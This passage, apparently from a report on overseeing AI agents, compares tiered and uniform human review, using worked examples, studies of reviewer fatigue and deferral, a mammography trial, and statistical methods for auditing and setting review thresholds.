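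Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 weekly cases are high-harm, such as refunds to many customers at once. An error in one of these does 100 units of harm, and an error in any other case does 1 unit. The agent gets 5% of each kind wrong, so without review the expected weekly harm is 500 units from high-harm cases and 45 from the rest.

One employee reviews the work. If they review up to 200 cases a week, they have about 12 minutes for each and catch 80% of errors. If they review all 1,000, they have less than two and a half minutes for each and catch 20%.

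| Policy | Errors caught, of 50 | High-harm units escaped | Low-harm units escaped | Total escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 | 45 | 545 |
| Review all 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 36 | 436 |
| Review a random 200 | 8 | 420 | 38 | 458 |
| Review all 100 high-harm cases and 100 random others | 8 | 100 | 41 | 141 |

Tiered review lets through less than a third as much harm as reviewing everything, with a fifth as many reviews. But it catches 8 errors instead of 10, so a manager who judged reviewers by the number of mistakes they found would prefer reviewing everything, despite the greater harm. Customers with small refunds are also slightly worse off under tiering, since 41 of the 45 errors affecting them go uncaught, compared with 36 when everything is reviewed.

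The 100 random reviews in the tiered policy prevent only 4 units of harm. They are useful mainly because they can reveal errors in the low tier, including high-harm cases placed there by mistake.

### What would change the answer

These numbers are invented, so the points at which the ranking changes are more informative than the totals. Reviewing everything would be better if the employee still caught more than 74% of errors at full load, since 545 × (1 − 0.74) is about 141. That rate is almost as high as the 80% achieved with five times as long for each case.

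The shop could also hire more people. Five employees with 200 cases each would catch 80% of all errors and let through 109 units of harm each week, 32 fewer than tiering. Whether that justifies paying four more reviewers depends on what a unit of harm costs.

If extra time did not help, tiering would lose most of its advantage. If the employee caught 20% of errors regardless of the load, tiering would let through 444 units, slightly more than reviewing everything would, though it would still take only a fifth of the work. This is realistic for some kinds of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. More time for the same checks might not have helped.

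Sorting errors matter too. Let *m* be the share of high-harm errors that sit in the low tier, where staff review only one case in nine. Leaving aside a small change in the low-harm part, the escaped harm is:

100 × (1 − *m*) + 456 × *m* + 41

This equals 436, the figure for reviewing everything, when *m* is about 83%. Random sorting would put 90% of high-harm errors in the low tier, so under these assumptions even a poor risk score is enough to make tiering better than reviewing everything.

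The margin shrinks quickly if hurried reviewers catch more errors than assumed. If the employee caught 50% of errors at full load, reviewing everything would let through about 273 units, and tiering would no longer do better once 37% of high-harm errors were in the low tier. A shop could plausibly missort that many if the harm depended on facts missing from the request.

Tiering can beat reviewing everything even when the difference in harm is small. It breaks even when a high-harm error does about 1.7 times as much damage as a low-harm one, and does better above that ratio. If both kinds of error did equal damage, tiering would have no advantage over a random sample of the same size.

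An organization can estimate its own catch rates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known errors into the approval stream and measuring what share of them reviewers catch. It also suggests having people judge past cases that have no known answer, with enough time and resources, and then comparing those judgments with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference shows how much the load lowers the catch rate.

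### When more review makes each review worse

The example gives catch rates at only two loads. If the rate fell in a straight line between them, the best random sample would contain about 630 cases. The employee would catch 48% of the errors in those cases, and 381 units of harm would escape, less than if the employee reviewed a random 200 or all 1,000. With the tiered policy, the employee should stop at 200. Reviewing one more low-harm case would prevent about 0.04 units of harm, but the extra load would cause the employee to miss almost 0.4 more units among the high-harm cases.

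Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this effect for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions that an agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately difficult, including 54 ambiguous actions such as installing a package and 16 that looked alarming, most of which were harmless. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions below a threshold went through, and the others went to a reviewer. Turan assigned these costs:

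| Correct label | Cost of letting it through | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If an action is either safe or one that should be blocked, letting it through is worthwhile only when the chance that it should be blocked is below 2%. The scores were rarely good enough to establish that, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. A stronger model could let through only a few more actions. If the penalty for missing a dangerous action were smaller, the best policy would escalate less.

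The cost table treats the reviewer as reliable however many actions arrive. Turan then replaced this reviewer with one who tires. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of actions already reviewed and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews, and catches 20% from 65 reviews onwards.

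| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a reviewer capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 80 actions instead of all 125 would stop about 12 more of the 83 dangerous ones. The reviewer still gets far more than 25 because many dangerous actions score too low to be distinguished from safe ones. Even at the best review rate, a large share of the dangerous actions gets through.

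An agent can take a dangerous action by honest mistake during a long series of routine ones. Turan calculated how likely a reviewer with a capacity of 25 escalated actions is to approve such a mistake. If the system escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer has about a 40% chance of approving a dangerous action that follows 50 routine ones. If the system escalates only 26%, the reviewer stays fully reliable for about 100 routine actions.

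Turan chose a formula for this fatigue without measuring it, and the finding that escalating everything is worse than escalating only some actions follows from that formula, as the paper acknowledges. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is not true of any real reviewer. The results count an action that needed only approval the same as one that needed blocking, so they show how to let through the fewest dangerous actions, which may not minimize harm. The model can show what a given rate of fatigue would imply, but an organization would have to measure the rate itself.

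There is better evidence that time pressure weakens review in general. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This decline occurred in real work with real consequences, but the examiners were short of time, which may not have the same effect as tiredness.

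### Disagreement about what is risky

Tiering also requires people to agree on which actions are risky. Turan tested this by having a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer and the compliance officer agreed fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47).

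The disagreement directly affects workload. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, so a team that escalated everything else would send a person 80 actions under the first view and 38 under the second. With a capacity of 50, that person could handle only the shorter list without tiring.

These raters were simulated and instructed to differ in attitude, so the figure of 0.52 is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree. The labels used to score the guard came from Turan alone, and the majority vote of the three simulated raters matched them only 74% of the time. A team can run the same test by having several employees sort the same cases separately. If they differ mainly in how cautious they are, better descriptions of the tiers may not help, and a manager has to decide how much risk the company accepts.

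### Assigning cases to people who tire or have limited time

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Much of this research assumes that the person can take any number of cases and is equally accurate all day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the first assumption. Its method, FALCON, sorts a series of images and counts how many it has given to a human expert. It may give the expert a hard image early on but handle an equally hard one itself later, when the expert is tired. It learns by trial and error on many simulated series, with upper and lower limits on the share of images that go to the expert.

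The simulated experts improve at first and then tire. On images of colon tissue, for example, they start at 80% to 90% accuracy, peak at 90% to 100% within the first ten images or so, and then fall to 60% to 70%. On all four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than four methods that ignored fatigue, whatever share of the work went to people. It also worked for simulated experts whose pattern of fatigue was not included in its training, which matters because a company is unlikely to know each employee's pattern.

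FALCON treats all errors as equally bad, so it cannot by itself be used to choose whether a tired reviewer should see a $20 refund or a $5,000 one. Its simulated experts also make errors at random, regardless of how hard the image is. Real people often struggle with the same cases that are hard for the system, so sending them those cases may help less than the simulation suggests.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, deal with costs and limited capacity. Their method, DeCCaF, assigns fraud alerts to a team:

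1. One model estimates the chance that the alert is real fraud.
2. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that alert correctly, using past decisions. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.
3. A program assigns the whole batch at once, to people or to the first model, so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible and nobody exceeds their limit.

Planning the whole batch together matters when one analyst is better at every kind of case. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of large refunds and 85% of small ones, while Ben is right on 70% and 80%. A rule that picks the best person for each case would always choose Ana. Now suppose each has time for only one case, and an error loses 100 units on the large refund and 1 unit on the small one. The expected loss is 5.2 units if Ana takes the large refund and Ben the small one, and about 30 if they swap.

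Across a range of fraud scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. Its nine analysts were simulated, and their accuracy did not depend on how much work they had already done. DeCCaF therefore models unequal error costs and FALCON models fatigue, but neither models both. In both, the person gives their own answer, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work usually sees the agent's answer and may follow it.

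### When a person makes the result better

The formula for escaped harm counts errors that reviewers catch but not good work that they spoil. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both effects together. They asked online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and paid them for accuracy. GPT-4o estimated the chance that each statement was true, and the researchers corrected its estimates to match the actual frequencies.

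In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate shown. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, which was better than the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and leave the rest to people.

The researchers tested this policy and several others in a second stage with 2,000 participants:

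| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. But once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the others made no clear difference. An estimate near 50% gives them little information. If people must make every decision, the estimate is worth showing, since it raised their accuracy by 3.5 points.

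The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they marked as certainly true and 29% of those they marked as certainly false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's estimate properly would add only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating favoured neither answer.

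The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the effect of using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people and improve accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 45.5% and 2.3 points with GPT-4o. If people reviewed and decided every statement with Sol's estimate in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

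These newer figures are predictions based on how participants behaved in 2024, not results from a new experiment. They also depend on the answer key, which the researchers found to be wrong or ambiguous for 12 of the 20 statements they examined where Sol disagreed with it. A gain of 0.4 points could easily disappear with better labels. The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on most statements, and an employee who knows the shop's customers might add much more.

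The experiment counted every error equally, whereas an organization would have to weight any gain in accuracy by the harm at stake. The experiment's rule also relied on corrected estimates, but many agents' confidence is a poor guide to which of their work is better.

### How much review an agent needs

Agents that are equally accurate can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose choosing the cheapest review policy that makes an agent and its reviewers reliable enough together. When an agent's confidence decides which cases go to a person, the combined reliability is:

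(share accepted without review × accuracy on those cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success on those cases)

One study tested 16 agent systems that audited patients' records, for example to determine whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. Without human help, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. In 1,000 audits, that is 96 more reviews for GPT-5.4, although the two agents are almost equally accurate on their own.

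Chatrath and colleagues choose the confidence threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, so that a threshold that did well on the first set only by chance does not pass. The method can also calculate how good reviewers must be for the policy to meet its target. A team could compare that figure with its reviewers' results on a test with known errors. The audits relied on an assumption about how well reviewers would do. The calculation also gives every failure the same weight unless the user adds a limit on severe ones.

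### A trial of tiered review in medicine

The Swedish MASAI trial, a large randomised trial in breast screening, compared the two policies. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the images at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

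Tiering reduced the reading work by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Tiering also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant rise in false positives. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then compared interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include some that the radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with tiering and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for showing that tiering was no worse.

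The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images, so tiering may not explain the additional cancers found. Mammograms vary much less than an agent's tasks, and doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. A radiologist also read every image in the trial, so the trial supports giving low-risk work a lighter human check, which is safer than giving it none.

### When the top tier outgrows its reviewers

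Tiering may only postpone the problem if agents keep producing more. Naito points out that careful review is possible only while the number of items multiplied by the time each needs stays within the reviewers' available time. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity would be enough for only 2.6 years. In the shop, the high-harm cases would grow from 100 to 200 in that time and take up all 200 careful reviews, leaving none for the low tier.

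Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review. The model is theoretical and concerns institutions such as patent offices and courts, which cannot control how much people submit. A company that runs its own agents has more control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's load for each risk tier. When the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Otherwise, staff will probably keep up by reading less carefully, and the approval records will look the same.

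### Conditions that favour each policy

In mixed review, reviewers check the highest-risk cases in full and the others more lightly or at random. This suits an organization that knows some of the sources of harm but does not fully trust how it sorts cases by risk.

| Condition | Policy it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have enough time to check every case carefully | Uniform | In the 1,000-case example, five reviewers let through less harm than tiering did |
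| The agent or the type of work is new | Uniform, with a random sample if there are too many cases | Nobody knows yet which cases go wrong |
| Errors do similar harm in every case | Uniform, usually a random sample | Sorting by harm has nothing to work with |
| People are entitled to equal scrutiny | Uniform | Tiering gives some of them less protection |
| A small, recognisable group of cases carries most of the harm | Tiered | A few careful reviews can prevent most of the damage |
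| Reviewers catch far fewer errors when they are busy | Tiered | Each routine review weakens the important ones |
| The agent is more accurate than reviewers on routine work | Tiered | Reviewers who overrule it may make the results worse |
| Similar requests can do very different amounts of harm | Mixed | Some high-harm cases will end up in the low tier |
| Staff disagree about which cases are risky | Mixed, once a manager has set the limits | A lighter check covers cases that others would have put in the top tier |
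| An automated check is cheap but misses some serious errors | Mixed | The program can check everything while people take the high-harm cases |
| High-harm work is growing faster than the review team | Tiered or mixed, with a limit on the agents' output | Sorting alone will not keep the top tier within capacity |

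## Sampling the work that nobody reviewed

Under tiered review, most outputs reach their users without anyone reading them closely. In the 1,000-case example, the employee saw only one in nine of the low-harm cases. An audit estimates how many of the others are bad by having someone judge a random sample with care:

1. List every output from the period by tier, including those the checks stopped, and use random numbers to draw a sample from each tier.
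2. Hide the tier, the agent's confidence, the critic's verdict and the first reviewer's decision. The auditor judges each output against its acceptance criteria, with access to the original records.
3. For each tier, estimate the share of accepted outputs that are bad and the share of good outputs that the checks stopped.
4. Loosen the tier, tighten it or leave it alone, by a rule that the team wrote down before drawing the sample.

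Hiding the earlier verdict keeps auditors from anchoring on it, and a fixed rule keeps managers from explaining away an inconvenient result. Auditors may also check flagged outputs, but they should leave these out of the estimate because they probably contain more errors than the rest.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditors find no errors in 300 outputs from the lightest tier. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

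(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. This limit comes from the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the sample size. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to plan safety studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for example, the planners calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

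The rule assumes that the auditors notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harm. If auditors catch only 70% of errors, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 3 / (0.7 × 300), or about 1.4%. The rule also assumes that the outputs are independent. Three hundred refunds that all followed the same policy document are closer to one test of that document than to 300 tests of the agent.

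A limit of 1% may be good enough for small mistakes, but it is far too high for rare, severe ones. Suppose that once in 10,000 cases, the agent refunds every buyer of a product instead of one. A sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a case, so the audit would almost always miss the problem. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. At 900 low-tier cases a week, staff would have to review every one for about 33 weeks.

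The same arithmetic applies in medicine. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for liver-cancer markers that healthy tissue lacks. The search found 981 candidates with no trace in matched healthy samples, but given the number of samples, the evidence supported that absence for only 8. For rare severe errors, the shop is better off with a hard limit in its software, such as a cap on the number of payments in one action, than with a larger sample.

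### Weighting and dividing the sample

A purely random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Jarmak describes a workload in which 950 of every 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Taking 40 of each kind gives a steadier figure, but the auditors must weight the results to match the real workload.

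Suppose the shop's agent produces 10,000 outputs a month, with 8,000 in the Act tier, 1,800 in Notify and 200 in Approve. Auditors check 100 from each tier and find 1 bad output in Act, 5 in Notify and 10 in Approve. The raw error rate is 16 / 300, or 5.3%, but this counts the Approve tier as heavily as the much larger Act tier. Multiplying each tier's error rate by its number of outputs gives an estimated 80 + 90 + 20 = 190 bad outputs, or 1.9% of the total.

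If the aim is to estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, tiers with more outputs or more varied verdicts should get more of the sample. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes software that does this with Neyman allocation. Each tier's share of the sample is proportional to *N* × *s*, where *N* is the number of outputs in the tier and *s* is the standard deviation of their verdicts. For an error rate *p*, *s* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

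| Tier | Outputs | Expected error rate | *N* × *s* | Sample by size alone | Sample by Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 8,000 | 1% | 796 | 240 | 191 |
| Notify | 1,800 | 5% | 392 | 54 | 94 |
| Approve | 200 | 10% | 60 | 6 | 15 |

Neyman allocation improves precision only slightly here. The margin of error for the overall rate is about 1.4 percentage points with Neyman allocation, 1.5 with allocation by size and 1.7 with a sample of 100 from each tier. Weighting by harm changes the allocation more. If an error in the Approve tier does 20 times as much damage as one elsewhere, the shop can multiply that tier's *N* × *s* by 20, which raises its sample from 15 to 151.

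If the last audit found no errors in a tier, its *s* is zero and the formula would stop sampling it. Replacing the zero with the upper limit from the rule of three avoids this. Merad and colleagues also advise getting at least 50 human verdicts per tier before relying on the usual formulas for margins of error, so 15 would be too few to judge the Approve tier separately.

Auditors can also give each output its own chance of selection, for example a higher one if the critic was unsure about it. Each selected output is weighted by 1 divided by its chance, so an output with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten outputs. A poor measure of doubt makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. However, the estimate leaves out any output that has no chance of selection.

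### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An audit of accepted work shows what errors got through, but it takes many careful judgements to find a few. Planting known errors in the normal queue measures more directly how well reviewers catch them.

Suppose the shop plants 40 bad refunds over several months and reviewers catch 12, or 30%. In the same period, they reject 18 real bad refunds. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 18 / 0.3 = 60 real errors, and reviewers missed 42 of them. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%, which puts the number of real errors between about 40 and 100. Allowing for chance in the number of real errors caught would widen that range.

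The estimate also depends on planted and real errors being equally hard to see. If the planted errors are easier to spot and reviewers catch only 15% of the real ones, then there were about 120 real errors and reviewers missed about 102 of them. The best source of planted errors is the shop's own past mistakes, especially ones that customers or auditors found after a reviewer had approved them. The payment system must recognise planted cases, so that approving one does not pay out a refund.

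A hospital has shown that planting known cases among real ones can work in practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The software displayed a notice that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal result. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Evans and colleagues suggest making the method a routine part of quality control.

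### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic. They missed only 12% of the same cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

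Laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first such experiment on visual search, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

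The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Airport security staff already work with planted targets. The screening software projects images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener immediately after a catch. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe this practice in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where they tested whether planted targets also improve the detection of real ones. Students searched for a rare T or a rare O among similar letters. When every planted target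 was the same letter, the students found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other.

For the shop, this suggests that planting refunds with wrong amounts may help reviewers find other wrong amounts but not missed deadline extensions, so the planted errors should cover every kind of serious mistake the shop knows about. Planted errors also may not replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two independent readers with a single reader who also received many planted targets, at about the same workload. The planted targets led to more hits and more false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. The participants were not radiologists, and the images were artificial.

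In these studies, people scan an image for a visible object, usually for seconds. A refund reviewer has to read documents and may need to notice a missing fact, so the exact miss rates do not apply. The shift in expectations probably does apply, since someone who has approved hundreds of good refunds has reason to expect another good one. If so, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves, and a test in which half the cases are bad will overstate how well reviewers do in daily work. Auditors of a light tier face the same problem, so their samples should contain planted errors too.

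In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every case whether they were right made them more reluctant to report a target, probably because most of the messages confirmed that nothing was there. The shop could give reviewers feedback on planted errors, including the ones they missed, without confirming every correct approval.

### Combining machine verdicts with human ones

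A critic can judge all 10,000 outputs while auditors judge only 300, but its verdicts alone may be badly biased. On about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, described in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences only 68% of the time. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human verdicts to measure and remove the bias. Counting a bad output as 1 and a good one as 0, the estimate is:

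Error rate = (critic's average on the outputs nobody judged) − (average of critic's verdict minus auditor's verdict on the outputs both judged)

Suppose auditors find 30 bad outputs in a random 300, or 10%. The critic flagged 36 of the same 300, or 12%, including 24 of the 30 bad ones, so it overstates the error rate by 2 percentage points. If it flags 11% of the other 9,700 outputs, the corrected estimate is 9%. The 95% interval is:

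estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 300 + variance of the critic's verdicts / 9,700)

This gives 9% ± 2.8 points, compared with 10% ± 3.4 points from the human verdicts alone. Reaching ± 2.8 points without the critic would take about 430 human verdicts. A worse critic widens the interval but does not make it invalid. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that these intervals are valid and that those of an earlier method are not.

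Merad and colleagues tried the approach on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants that experts had labelled as safe or risky. A model judged 65.5% of them risky, while the experts judged 52.5% risky. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the share of risky conversations from what remained. Combined with the model's verdicts, the 100 labels were as informative as 143 to 157 labels on their own. Without correction, the model's verdicts gave a narrow interval that was nearly always wrong.

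The benefit shrinks when errors are rare. Later versions of the method also adjust the weight given to the critic. With the best weight and many outputs that no human has judged, *n* human verdicts are worth about *n* / (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the auditors'. For a critic with the Universal Verifier's error rates against outside labels (8% misses, 31% false alarms), *r* is 0.49 if 20% of runs are bad, and 100 human verdicts are worth about 132. If only 2% are bad, *r* is 0.18 and 100 human verdicts are worth about 103, because nearly everything the critic flags is good. A critic like this would therefore save the auditors almost no work in a light tier.

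Auditors must also choose cases independently of what they have just found. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume such a fixed sampling plan. When an auditor finds one bad refund, it is useful to look for similar ones, but those extra cases do not belong in the estimate.

### Setting a threshold with an error limit

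A shop can also use human labels to help decide which outputs to send to a person. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to set a threshold that keeps the average error below a chosen limit. For the shop, an error would be a bad output that the system accepts without review.

Suppose auditors have judged 499 outputs, each with a score from the critic, and the shop wants at most 2% of all outputs to be bad and accepted. For each possible threshold, it counts the labelled outputs that are bad but score high enough to skip review. Call this number *k*. The shop then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

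(*k* + 1) / (499 + 1) ≤ 0.02

So at most nine of the labelled outputs can be both bad and accepted. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next output is an error. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the shop would need at least 9,999 labelled outputs with no accepted errors, so this method does not solve the problem of rare severe harm either.

The guarantee limits the share of all outputs that are both bad and accepted without review. With a 2% limit, if half of the outputs go to a person, up to 4% of the accepted half could be bad. The limit also applies only to the average across all work, so a type of work that makes up a tenth of the total could have an error rate of 11% if the rate elsewhere is 1%. Finally, the guarantee treats every reviewed output as safe. If reviewers miss 30% of the errors they see, the shop should count 0.3 of an error for each bad output it sends them.

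The proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the error being limited. This holds for the number of bad outputs accepted, but not for the share of accepted outputs that are bad, which can rise if the higher threshold removes mostly good ones. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses related tests to limit that share. Some limits can't be met without a lot of review. If a fraction *μ* of outputs is bad and the limit for accepted outputs is *α*, the system must withhold at least (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*) of them, even if its score perfectly separates good outputs from bad. One model had a 24% error rate when picking out names in news text, so a 10% limit meant withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs.

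### When the model, tools or users change

Both methods assume that the labelled outputs and the new ones come from the same mix of cases. If the shop replaces its model, gives the refund tool new abilities or starts selling to businesses, the old labels may not describe the new work. Merad and colleagues say this is the assumption most often violated in practice, typically because the labels are older than the outputs being judged.

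Kotte tested thresholds set on one dataset and used on another, with six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. When the models' own error rate exceeded the limit, the threshold failed to keep errors within it in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not fix this, though it helped when the data changed gradually. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studies agents' tool calls and also finds that a fixed threshold fails more often the more the new data differ from the old. It recommends measuring the shift and setting a new threshold before violations exceed the limit.

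The shop can measure the shift without new labels by comparing this month's mix of request types, tools and critic scores with the mix in the labelled set. But a new model can make new mistakes on the same requests, so the shop needs fresh labels whenever the model changes, even if the mix looks identical.

### Rules for changing a tier

Jarmak recommends giving an agent more freedom one step at a time, with some actions always requiring approval. Each class of action is treated separately, so a good record with exchanges would not count as evidence about refunds. Mo likewise suggests lighter oversight where people have checked an agent extensively and heavier oversight for new uses. In Burugupalli and colleagues' VITAL framework, the risk of a use determines how closely to monitor it and what should trigger a new validation. None of these works tests a specific rule for changing tiers, so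 a team has to choose its own numbers and work out how often they would lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose the shop tolerates an error rate of 1% and audits 300 outputs from a tier each month. It loosens the tier if it finds no errors, leaves it alone after one to six, and tightens it after seven or more:

| True error rate | Chance of loosening | Chance of no change | Chance of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
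| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | Almost none |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 4% | Almost none | 4% | 96% |

This works well for a single audit but less well over a year. A tier with a true error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one clean sample in 12 months, so the shop would often relax its review of that tier because of a lucky sample. If the shop requires two clean samples in a row, the chance of this happening in any given pair of months is about 0.2%. Merad and colleagues' software provides confidence limits that stay valid however often someone checks them, but they average over the whole history, so a long good period delays the alarm when quality drops. Using only recent months makes the alarm more sensitive.

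A sensible set of rules for loosening would be:

- Require two clean samples, and enlarge them if auditors miss planted errors. With a catch rate of 70%, about 430 outputs do the work of 300.
- Move one class of action by one step, and keep auditing it at the same rate or higher for the next few months.
- Never loosen a tier for actions that could do severe, irreversible harm on the strength of a sample alone.

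Tightening should be easier, because extra review usually does less damage than missed errors:

- After one severe error, move that class of action to a stricter tier immediately and find out why the checks missed it.
- After seven or more ordinary errors in a sample, tighten the tier without waiting for another audit.
- After a change of model, tools, policy or users, return the affected work to the stricter tier until a fresh sample supports loosening it.

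Stricter review adds to reviewer load, so the shop may have to slow the agent while the tier is tight.

### Signs of a failing system

Between audits, a few figures that the system already records can give a warning, such as a near-total approval rate. If reviewers approve 99.5% of the outputs they see, the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The audit can distinguish these cases. If it finds that 5% of the outputs sent to reviewers were bad, reviewers who rejected only 0.5% approved at least 90% of the bad outputs.

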